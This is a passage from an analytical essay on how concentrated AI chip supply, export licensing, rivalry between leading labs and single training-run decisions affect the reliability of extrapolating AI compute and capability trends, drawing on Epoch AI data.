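AI *accelerators*, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic, come from few designers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the world total. Google's TPU accounted for nearly 4 million, or about 19%. Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. *H* is about 0.47, which gives 2.1 effective designers. These shares cover all chips sold since 2022, and those for a single quarter could differ.

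The designers rely on even fewer manufacturers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates the processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. It also does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Huawei's chips are the main exception. Chinese companies own just over 5% of world computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Huawei's chips make up only part of that, so TSMC's share of fabrication must be around 95%. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all *high-bandwidth memory*, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. With three makers, *H* cannot be below one-third.

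| Layer | Largest share | *H* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI chips, whole world | OpenAI, about 11% | 0.03 or more | at most 31 |
| Nvidia's customers | Microsoft, 21% | 0.08 or more | at most 12 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, 25% | 0.11–0.15 | 7–9 |
| Use by five leading developers | OpenAI, 28% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | at least a third | 0.33 or more | at most 3 |
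| Accelerator design | Nvidia, 65% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 95% | about 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 1 | 1 |

Which row matters depends on where the shortage is. An accelerator needs a processor, packaging, memory and a powered place in a data centre, and a surplus of one cannot replace another. If *F*, *P*, *M* and *D* are the numbers of accelerators that the year's supply of each could support, the number that go into service is

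*Q* = min(*F*, *P*, *M*, *D*)

Suppose there are enough processors for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 9 million, data-centre space for 8 million and memory for 7 million. Only 7 million go into service. Cutting memory output by a tenth would reduce *Q* by a tenth, while the same cut in processor output would leave it unchanged. The volatility of *Q* is then the memory makers' σ√*H*, however many companies buy the finished chips. With independent shocks of 30%, it would be 17% for three equal memory makers, compared with 10.6% for eight equal owners.

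A supply chain's output can vary less than the capacity of each supplier in it. Suppose four suppliers plan for the same capacity and each typically ends up 10% above or below it, independently of the others. The smallest of the four capacities limits the chain's output, and it will average about 10% below plan but vary by only about 7%. So a chain mainly lowers output, and a trend line drawn through past output already includes that loss.

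Extrapolation is less reliable when the input that limits output changes. Imagine that processor supply doubles every year, while memory supply grows by only 50% a year but starts with 30% to spare. Output doubles on schedule for about eleven months, then memory becomes the limit and growth drops to 50% a year. Nothing in the earlier curve would have shown this coming. To predict it, a forecaster would have needed the memory makers' expansion plans.

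Buyers can sometimes avoid a shortage by switching to another chip design. One industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI believes that Google has had to buy Nvidia processors in large numbers because it could not get enough of its own TPUs. But TSMC fabricates both, and both need high-bandwidth memory, so switching helps only when the shortage is limited to one design.

In early 2025, the racks that held Nvidia's GB200 processors overheated, and many cloud companies had to wait months to use servers they had already received. A problem at one supplier thus delayed many of its customers at the same time.

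Epoch AI reasons that customers will not keep buying chips they cannot install, so continued growth in Nvidia's sales suggests that no severe bottleneck persisted. Inventory also absorbs short interruptions in supply. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, or roughly four weeks' worth. That is enough to cover a late shipment but not a year in which a supplier builds too few factories.

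The memory shortage of 2026 was closer to that longer kind, and the makers' own decisions contributed to it. When memory prices collapsed in 2022, SK Hynix announced that it would cut its investment for 2023 by more than half. Memory factories take years to build, so a cut during a slump limits supply in the next boom. Makers can switch existing factories to high-bandwidth memory much sooner, but they then produce less ordinary memory. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each unit gained means about three units lost. In December 2025 Micron also announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory business, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

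Three makers' choices thus affected everyone who buys memory, but not equally. A company that sells expensive accelerators can usually outbid one that sells phones, so a shortage may affect phones and laptops well before it slows AI. Whether AI's growth trends continue depends on whether the makers can keep diverting wafers from a limited supply for as long as demand grows.

### Export licences for the H20 and H200

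Governments come closest to being a single decision-maker. Nvidia designed the H20, a restricted version of its AI processors, to comply with American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 would need a licence too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

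Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had received licences to export the H200 but had not begun shipping it by the end of its fiscal quarter in January 2026. In April 2026 the company was still preparing to export it. In the last quarter in which Nvidia sold any H20 chips, it sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China.

Extrapolating from past sales would have been useless for forecasting Nvidia's official sales to China. American policy changed direction in April, July and December, and nothing in the earlier sales figures could have predicted any of those changes. A forecaster who studied the officials involved might have done a little better, but even one who correctly guessed the December decision would have been wrong about January's shipments.

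The same decisions made almost no difference to the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. If licences had doubled their holdings overnight, the world total would have risen by about 5%, which is 16 days' growth if the total triples each year. Even that overstates the effect when supply is short, because other buyers would have bought the chips that went to China.

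Even if the US government completely controls legal chip exports to China, it may have only partial control over how much computing power the country gets. Licences affected which chips Chinese companies bought. Over the past year, while official Nvidia exports were paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. AMD sold $390 million of its export-compliant chip there in 2025. But Chinese companies could also get computing power outside the licensing system. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, compared with a median estimate of 400,000 bought officially from Nvidia since 2022. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres, which US rules still allowed in early 2026.

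### How free the owners are

Google may own a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it isn't free to use them all as it chooses. About half of its AI computing power serves customers of its cloud business. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and five years is typical in the industry, so a cloud company that changed its mind about AI could not simply take the chips back. Epoch AI points out that outside investors co-own some of the data centres it assigns to technology companies, and that others are collateral for loans. A company's board can also refuse a budget. Critics of the concentration figures can fairly say that counting chips by owner ignores these limits on what one company can decide.

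However, the customers who constrain the owners are also few, and several are owners too. CoreWeave's largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72% of its revenue in 2025. If Microsoft effectively controlled that share of CoreWeave's chips, its share of the world total would rise from 17.5% to about 20.5%, and the effective number of owners would fall from 8.1 to 7.4. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips. If those chips supplied half of Anthropic's power capacity, Anthropic was using about 58% of the second-generation Trainiums Amazon had deployed. Amazon's decisions about Trainium depend heavily on Anthropic, so the two companies are not independent decision-makers.

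The objection is stronger if it concerns the size of the shocks rather than the number of decision-makers. A five-year contract stops both parties from reacting to a bad quarter. That lowers σ, and the volatility of the total falls in proportion, even though *H* stays the same. But a contract does not protect growth beyond what has been signed for, and if the stock of chips tripled each year, those in place at the end of 2025 would be only about a ninth of the stock two years later.

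New projects can be less predictable when several parties have a veto. If an owner, a lender and a main customer must all agree to a data centre, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all three will agree only 73% of the time. Because a single refusal stops the project, their decisions don't average out as they would if the others could go ahead anyway.

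## Totals and records: when another lab takes the leader's place

A veto that stops one company's data centre matters less to a forecast if a rival builds an equivalent one at about the same time. This is the main reply to premise 3, the claim that a few decisions do not average out. The premise may be true of sums and averages, but many AI forecasts are not about either.

A *total series* adds up every actor's contribution, as with the world's stock of AI chips, so a change by one actor affects the total in proportion to that actor's share. If all of Google's AI chips had failed at the end of 2025, the world total would have fallen by about a quarter, or roughly three months' growth if the stock triples each year. A *record series* follows only the best or largest case, such as the highest score any model has reached on a test. The second-best laboratory could close without affecting today's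 record, and if the leader withdrew, the record would stall only until a rival passed its last result.

### A pause by the leader

Suppose the leader reaches each level of capability on a steady schedule, and the second-placed laboratory reaches the same level *g* months later. This delay is the *runner-up gap*. If the leader pauses for *d* months, it reaches the next level *d* months late, while the runner-up still arrives *g* months after the original date. Whichever arrives first sets the record, so the record's delay is

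min(*d*, *g*)

If the leading lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause by the leader delays progress at the frontier by six weeks, because the leader resumes before the rival catches up. A pause of six months or two years delays it by only two months, because the rival then takes the lead. A pause by the runner-up alone causes no delay.

The same reasoning applies to any number of laboratories. If laboratory *i* normally trails the leader by *g*ᵢ months and pauses for *d*ᵢ months, the record is delayed by the smallest value of *g*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ. If every laboratory pauses for *d* months, the smallest value is the leader's, since its gap is zero, and the record is delayed by *d* months. If only the first two laboratories pause for six months and the third normally trails the leader by five, the record is delayed by five months.

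Rivalry also makes the date of a record less sensitive to one laboratory's bad luck. Suppose five laboratories aim to reach a level on the same date, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. The average of their dates would have a standard deviation of 1.3 months. The earliest date, which sets the record, would have a standard deviation of about two months and would fall about three and a half months before the target on average. The record date therefore varies more than the average but less than a single laboratory's date. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the earliest date would rise to about 2.6 months, because the rivals who might replace a late leader would often be late too.

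Rivals don't limit good surprises in the same way. If the leader jumps *j* months ahead of schedule, the record moves ahead by all *j* months. The same jump by the runner-up moves the record ahead by only *j* − *g* months, or not at all if *j* is smaller than *g*. One laboratory can therefore raise the record alone by choosing an unusually large training run, however many competitors it has.

### What the model omits

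The formula assumes that the runner-up would keep its pace without a leader to follow. But laboratories learn from each other's releases. They can see which methods work and can use *distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far distillation and talent can make up for a lack of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined.

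Suppose a runner-up catches up with a paused leader and then advances at only a fraction *k* of the usual speed. If the gap was *g* months and the pause lasts *d* months, with *d* greater than *g*, the record will be *g* + (1 − *k*)(*d* − *g*) months behind schedule when the pause ends. With a two-month gap, a six-month pause and *k* of one-half, the delay is four months, compared with two if the runner-up kept the usual speed. If the runner-up can only copy, *k* is zero and the delay is the full six months. A small gap between two laboratories is therefore weak evidence that either could replace the other for long.

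A rival may also slow down once the pressure eases. If the runner-up responds to the leader's pause by delaying its own work by *r* months, the frontier is delayed by min(*d*, *g* + *r*) months. Three extra months would raise the delay from the six-month pause from two months to five. If every rival paused as long as the leader did, substitution would not shorten the delay at all. A rival that sees a chance to win customers might speed up instead, which would make *r* negative.

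The gap between public releases can also differ from the actual gap between labs. Epoch AI points out that leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A runner-up with a finished but unreleased model could respond to the leader's pause much sooner than past release dates suggest.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Testing the reply requires a series of record scores that covers many developers and several years. Single benchmarks rarely stay useful that long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines over 50 benchmarks into one scale.

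*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the statistical model behind it. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, the expected score is 88% for a model two units above the difficulty and 12% for a model two units below it. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

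The formula leaves the units arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Each update refits all the data, so old scores can shift slightly. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the index overstate the models' ability.

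A single overall score cannot describe everything a model does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that includes images. When two laboratories have equal scores, one may therefore not fully replace the other in a particular field.

### The steady rate and the changes of leader

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That rate converts roughly to a doubling of METR's measure about every 4.3 months. Record models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

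Each of the 13 record models released from September 2024 to June 2026 scored within 2.2 points of the straight line on its release date, and 2.2 points equals about eight weeks' progress. Between releases, the record stays flat while the line rises. The day before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the record was over 4 points below the line, or about 16 weeks behind. Extrapolation still closely predicted the first record after June 2026. A line that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June gives 165 to 166 points for the first half of September, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 that month.

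GPT-4 held the record for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. This is a count of models, though The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes it as the lead changing hands 17 times. In the September 2026 data, which also contain 17 successors to GPT-4, the leading developer changed nine times, and in the other eight cases OpenAI beat its own record. OpenAI's models held first place on about 86% of the days between the release of GPT-4 and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

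Seven weeks therefore underestimates the runner-up gap. A better measure is the time from each record until a different developer matched it. For the 17 records that a rival had matched by June 2026, the median is 96 days. The table lists nine of these records.

| Record model | Score | First model from another developer to match it | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
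| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
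| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

Small score differences can greatly change the length of an individual gap. xAI's Grok 4 missed o3's score by 0.15 points in July 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.09 points in February 2026. Both differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If Grok 4 had counted as a match, the gap behind o3 would have been 84 days instead of 216. The median gap is less sensitive, since counting both near misses as matches lowers it only to 84 days. Even which model leads can depend on the edition of the index. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in July's data and 0.8 points ahead in September's.

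In September 2026 the gap was probably shorter than three months. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 to GPT-6 Astra's 166, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the two models level on its separate index. In the simple model, a pause by OpenAI alone would then have delayed the general record by at most about two months. It would not have delayed the software-engineering record, because Claude Fable 5.1 led Epoch AI's index for that field by 167 to 164.

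These gaps are weak evidence about the record for training compute. Grok 4, the largest run on public record, scored 146.9. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with roughly an eighth as much compute, though Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. A rival that can match the leader's test scores within three months might need much longer to match the leader's largest run, or might never try.

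### When one laboratory lifts the record

GPT-4 is the clearest case of a model raising the record above its trend. It scored about 3 points above the trend line for models without reasoning, which was half a year's progress at the time. No developer beat it for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then raised the record by only 0.3 points. A forecaster who expected competition to keep the record on a steady path would have missed both the jump and the flat period after it. Scores from 2023 rest on sparse data. Epoch AI also warns that it counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, though a stricter test would have made GPT-4's lead longer.

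OpenAI did something similar in September 2024, when its o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6, about a year's progress at the earlier rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek passed that score with its own reasoning model 130 days later, after OpenAI had shown that the method worked. How long DeepSeek would have taken without that example is unknown, so the 130 days cannot be used to estimate how soon the advance would have come if OpenAI had held back.

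Epoch AI's analyses differ somewhat on whether this advance also changed the growth rate. In one, progress sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year around April 2024, several months before o1-mini. If that date is right, reasoning models may have continued an acceleration that something else had started.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

If the leading American companies all stopped, the record would depend on developers further back. Many of them release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the earlier record models, and found that it lagged by four months on average. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

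Four months is probably too low an estimate of the lag. The method uses a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it is ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a higher central score raises the estimate to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, so their real lag may be longer than any of these figures.

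According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model that set a record in that period was American. The lag may have shortened since then. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level 133 days earlier.

On the simple model, a year-long halt by every American laboratory would therefore delay the record by about four to seven months. That estimate is less reliable than the one for a pause by OpenAI alone. Developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably depend more on the leaders' examples, so *k* could be well below 1. With a seven-month gap and *k* of one-half, the loss at the end of the year would be nine and a half months.

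### Whether the steady index shows substitution

Removing every OpenAI model from the data leaves the gain from June 2024 to June 2026 unchanged. The record was 130.0 at the start and 162.5 at the end, and Anthropic's models set both. On this evidence, rivals were close enough to take OpenAI's place. But the remaining scores still reflect what competitors learned from OpenAI's models.

Removing other developers' models instead gives less support for substitution. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026. When another developer took the lead, OpenAI usually passed the new mark soon afterwards: 40 days after Claude 3 Opus, 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Without those four models, the sequence of records would have looked nearly as steady. Most of the steadiness therefore came from OpenAI's regular releases,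 though competition may have made them regular.

By mid-November 2025 the record had fallen nearly 4 points behind the trend line. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro brought it back to within about 1 point, but this made a difference only for the 23 days until GPT-5.2 Pro.

A longer absence would be a better test, and the period after GPT-4 comes closest. OpenAI took 392 days to beat its own record, and Anthropic beat it only 40 days sooner. Rivals were much further behind in 2023 than in 2026, so this case mainly shows that substitution depends on the size of the gap.

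None of these episodes involved all the leading laboratories slowing down together, the one case that substitution cannot offset. Even if such a slowdown had a 20% chance of starting in any year, the chance of seeing none in the three and a quarter years from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would be about 48%. Economists call it a peso problem when a sample happens to miss a rare, large event.

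## Training runs and release dates as single choices

The record since GPT-4 shows no slowdown across the whole field, but an older AI trend did break. In May 2018 OpenAI published a steep trend in training compute, and the largest training runs fell below it within about two years. This is the closest AI's history comes to a test of premise 4, that a smooth past is weak evidence of a smooth future when a few decisions determine the trend.

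### Why a run is one choice

A laboratory can't divide a training run as easily as a utility can build half the solar panels it planned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. Engineers settle most of a model's design before training starts. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying of the preparations that the company was aiming for another tenfold increase, that no single cluster had enough chips, and that many streams of work had to come together in a short time. A laboratory can stop such a run early or resume it from a saved copy, but the result still depends on one budget, one start date and one recipe.

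The choice of budget can move the training compute series furthest from its trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run that starts three months late is about a third below trend, while a run one-tenth of the expected size is 17 months behind.

Each run also depends on the ones before it. Epoch AI expects that investors who are unsure of their returns will pay for one step, see how the product does, and then reconsider. A disappointing model can therefore shrink the budget for the next one.

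Other limits apply to every laboratory and are easier to foresee. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains part of the reason: when algorithms improve quickly, a long run misses everything researchers discover after it begins. If compute has been growing fivefold a year, its growth will drop to about 3.6-fold once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

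### OpenAI's 2018 extrapolation

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its chart starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition system trained on two graphics processors, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and "being willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". It warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be sure the trend would stop soon.

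Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that. A run on the trend line would have needed roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

OpenAI had fitted its trend line to 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 93 systems from 2012 to 2022 and separated the unusually large projects from the rest. The table gives the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.

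| Group | Up to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projects | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| Unusually large projects | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| All projects | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |

Only seven large projects fall in the earlier period, which began in late 2015. A straight line accounted for 95% of the variation among them, yet compute in the large projects that followed took almost three times as long to double. The ordinary projects were scattered widely around their line, but the slope of that line did not change. This is just what we would expect from premises 1 and 4. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, though, because it sets 7 systems against 15 and because Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye before choosing a numerical threshold.

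AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, shows how far one choice could depart from the trend line. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) measures training in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Its version of the line reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, while GPT-3 itself used about 3,600. At a 3.4-month doubling, the same line would have stood at about 36 in October 2017. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860, which is about fifty times as much and a level the line would not reach until 2019.

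This also explains why accounts of the break differ. Lyzhov compared later runs with AlphaGo Zero and saw almost no growth. Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with the fitted line, so they could still describe the trend as more or less unbroken.

Two programs from one laboratory, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, still affect estimates of growth after 2018. Epoch AI found that they "single-handedly warp the trend" among the ten largest models at each date. Estimated growth is 3.3-fold a year with both included and 4.2-fold without them, a difference that compounds to a factor of about four over six years.

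### A ceiling anyone could calculate

Carey needed less than two months to work out that the 2018 trend could not last. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure that OpenAI first published, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). At that rate compute grows tenfold in just under a year. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly, by a factor of ten every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If one tenfold increase takes *c* years, a trend that starts at cost *A* reaches a limit *B* after

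*c* × log₁₀(*B*/*A*) years

Carey estimated that the largest project had cost $10 million and that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. That is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 tenfold steps, which would take about four years at the trend's pace. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could have sustained the trend for five or six years. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years, and Carey pointed out that private companies would be unable to sustain it that long.

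Cheaper chips could not have extended the trend much. Lohn and Musser calculated that the cost of a training run that kept to the trend would exceed US GDP in June 2026 if computing prices stayed constant. If the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every four years, that would happen only five months later.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel also argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of compute had bought less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. He considered this pessimistic reading normal in other fields. When drug companies spend more and more for a steady output of new medicines, for example, observers worry about the future of drug research. He therefore expected AI progress to slow soon. He was right about compute, but the slowdown in capability is hard to find, since METR's time horizon kept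 doubling about every seven months from 2019. Garfinkel also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so the data mattered most to someone who thought progress depended on what the least constrained team could do.

The ceiling explains only part of the failed forecast, because the trend broke well before anyone reached it. When OpenAI released GPT-3, an on-trend run would have cost $9.4 million at the prices Lohn and Musser used, which several companies could easily have paid. Even at the end of 2021, such a run would have cost about $450 million. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates that imply spending fell, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for DeepMind's AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

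Technical limits may have contributed to the slowdown. Epoch AI suggests that early projects were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could grow quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident of this. The need for such clusters would have slowed every laboratory, however many there were.

Why a forecast based on the trend failed depends on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. A forecast for 2020 failed mainly because the few organisations able to keep up with the trend did not try or did not yet know how. A forecast for 2024 would have failed whatever those organisations decided, as a page of arithmetic would have shown in 2018.

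### The slower trend

The growth that replaced the 2018 trend has been much easier to extrapolate. In 2024 Epoch AI put it at four to five times a year and checked that rate against the largest models since GPT-3. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, fourfold annual growth gives 1 × 10^25 for March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023. The largest models at those dates were GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25.

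This check makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the growth rate was estimated from data that include GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 supported growth rates from 3.2-fold a year for notable models to 6.9-fold a year for the largest ones. Those rates would have put GPT-4's training compute between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the actual figure, but its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

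The slower trend has held, at least in public data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth of fivefold a year since 2020 among the five largest language models at each date. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, growth was about 4.3-fold a year. A critic of premise 4 can fairly point out that a handful of companies produced this series and that it stayed close to the trend line for five years.

Growth in training costs also has a limit. Epoch AI finds that these costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025, so a run on that trend would cost $100 billion before the end of 2029.

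### GPT-5 and two series that parted

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reconstructs the decision to use less compute for GPT-5. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on *post-training*, the later training that makes a pretrained model useful. Then they learned to train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model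 with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but the company could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a model that large are slow and expensive, and OpenAI was short of suitable training problems and of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input text as for GPT-4o's.

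The effect on compute depends on which series one follows. If GPT-5 used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, it used about three times as much as GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth over the 29 months between the two OpenAI models would have multiplied compute by nearly fifty, so extrapolating from the company's flagship models would have given far too high a figure. GPT-5 did not affect the record for the largest run, which xAI had set with Grok 4 a month earlier. According to projections that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's total spending on research computing, including experiments, would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

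The change barely showed in the capability trends. GPT-5 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the index's trend line. Redwood Research had already described METR's time horizon as surprisingly smooth through the shift to reinforcement learning, which it attributed to many approaches and improvements averaging out.

A simpler explanation, at least for GPT-5, is that OpenAI wanted a better model, treated compute as one way to get it, and switched when a cheaper way appeared. When a developer chooses its inputs to reach a goal, the inputs will vary sharply while the output stays fairly steady, just as a driver keeps adjusting the pedals to hold a steady speed. Premise 4 should therefore worry forecasters of training compute more than forecasters of capability.

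A capability trend is protected from a single poor training choice only while a good alternative exists. Redwood Research judged that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which came from the largest pretraining runs it knew of, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. If reasoning methods had arrived two years later than they did, OpenAI's choice to spend a tenfold increase in compute on pretraining might well have produced a period with little measured progress.

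Epoch AI predicted that the fall in compute would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. That prediction seems to have been right. *GPT-6*, a timeline of the model's development, quotes an April 2026 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he loved the company's video generator, Sora, but that OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute" on its next models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Brockman called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 processors. The run used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, according to figures in *Slowdown After 2028*. Unless the run was much shorter than GPT-4.5's, it used between 2.5 and 6 times as much compute.

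### Models withheld, shelved and renamed

A developer can also change a published series after training has finished. Suppose that it completes better models at a steady rate *g* and releases each after a holding time. If the holding time is constant, the published series runs late but has the right slope. If the holding time lengthens by Δ months over a period of *T* months, published growth during that period averages

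*g*(1 − Δ/*T*)

Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 14 points a year on a capability index. If the delay before release grows from one month to four over a year, the published series gains only 10.5 points. If the delay returns to one month over the next year, the series gains 17.5. A forecaster would see a slowdown followed by an acceleration, although the laboratory worked at the same pace throughout.

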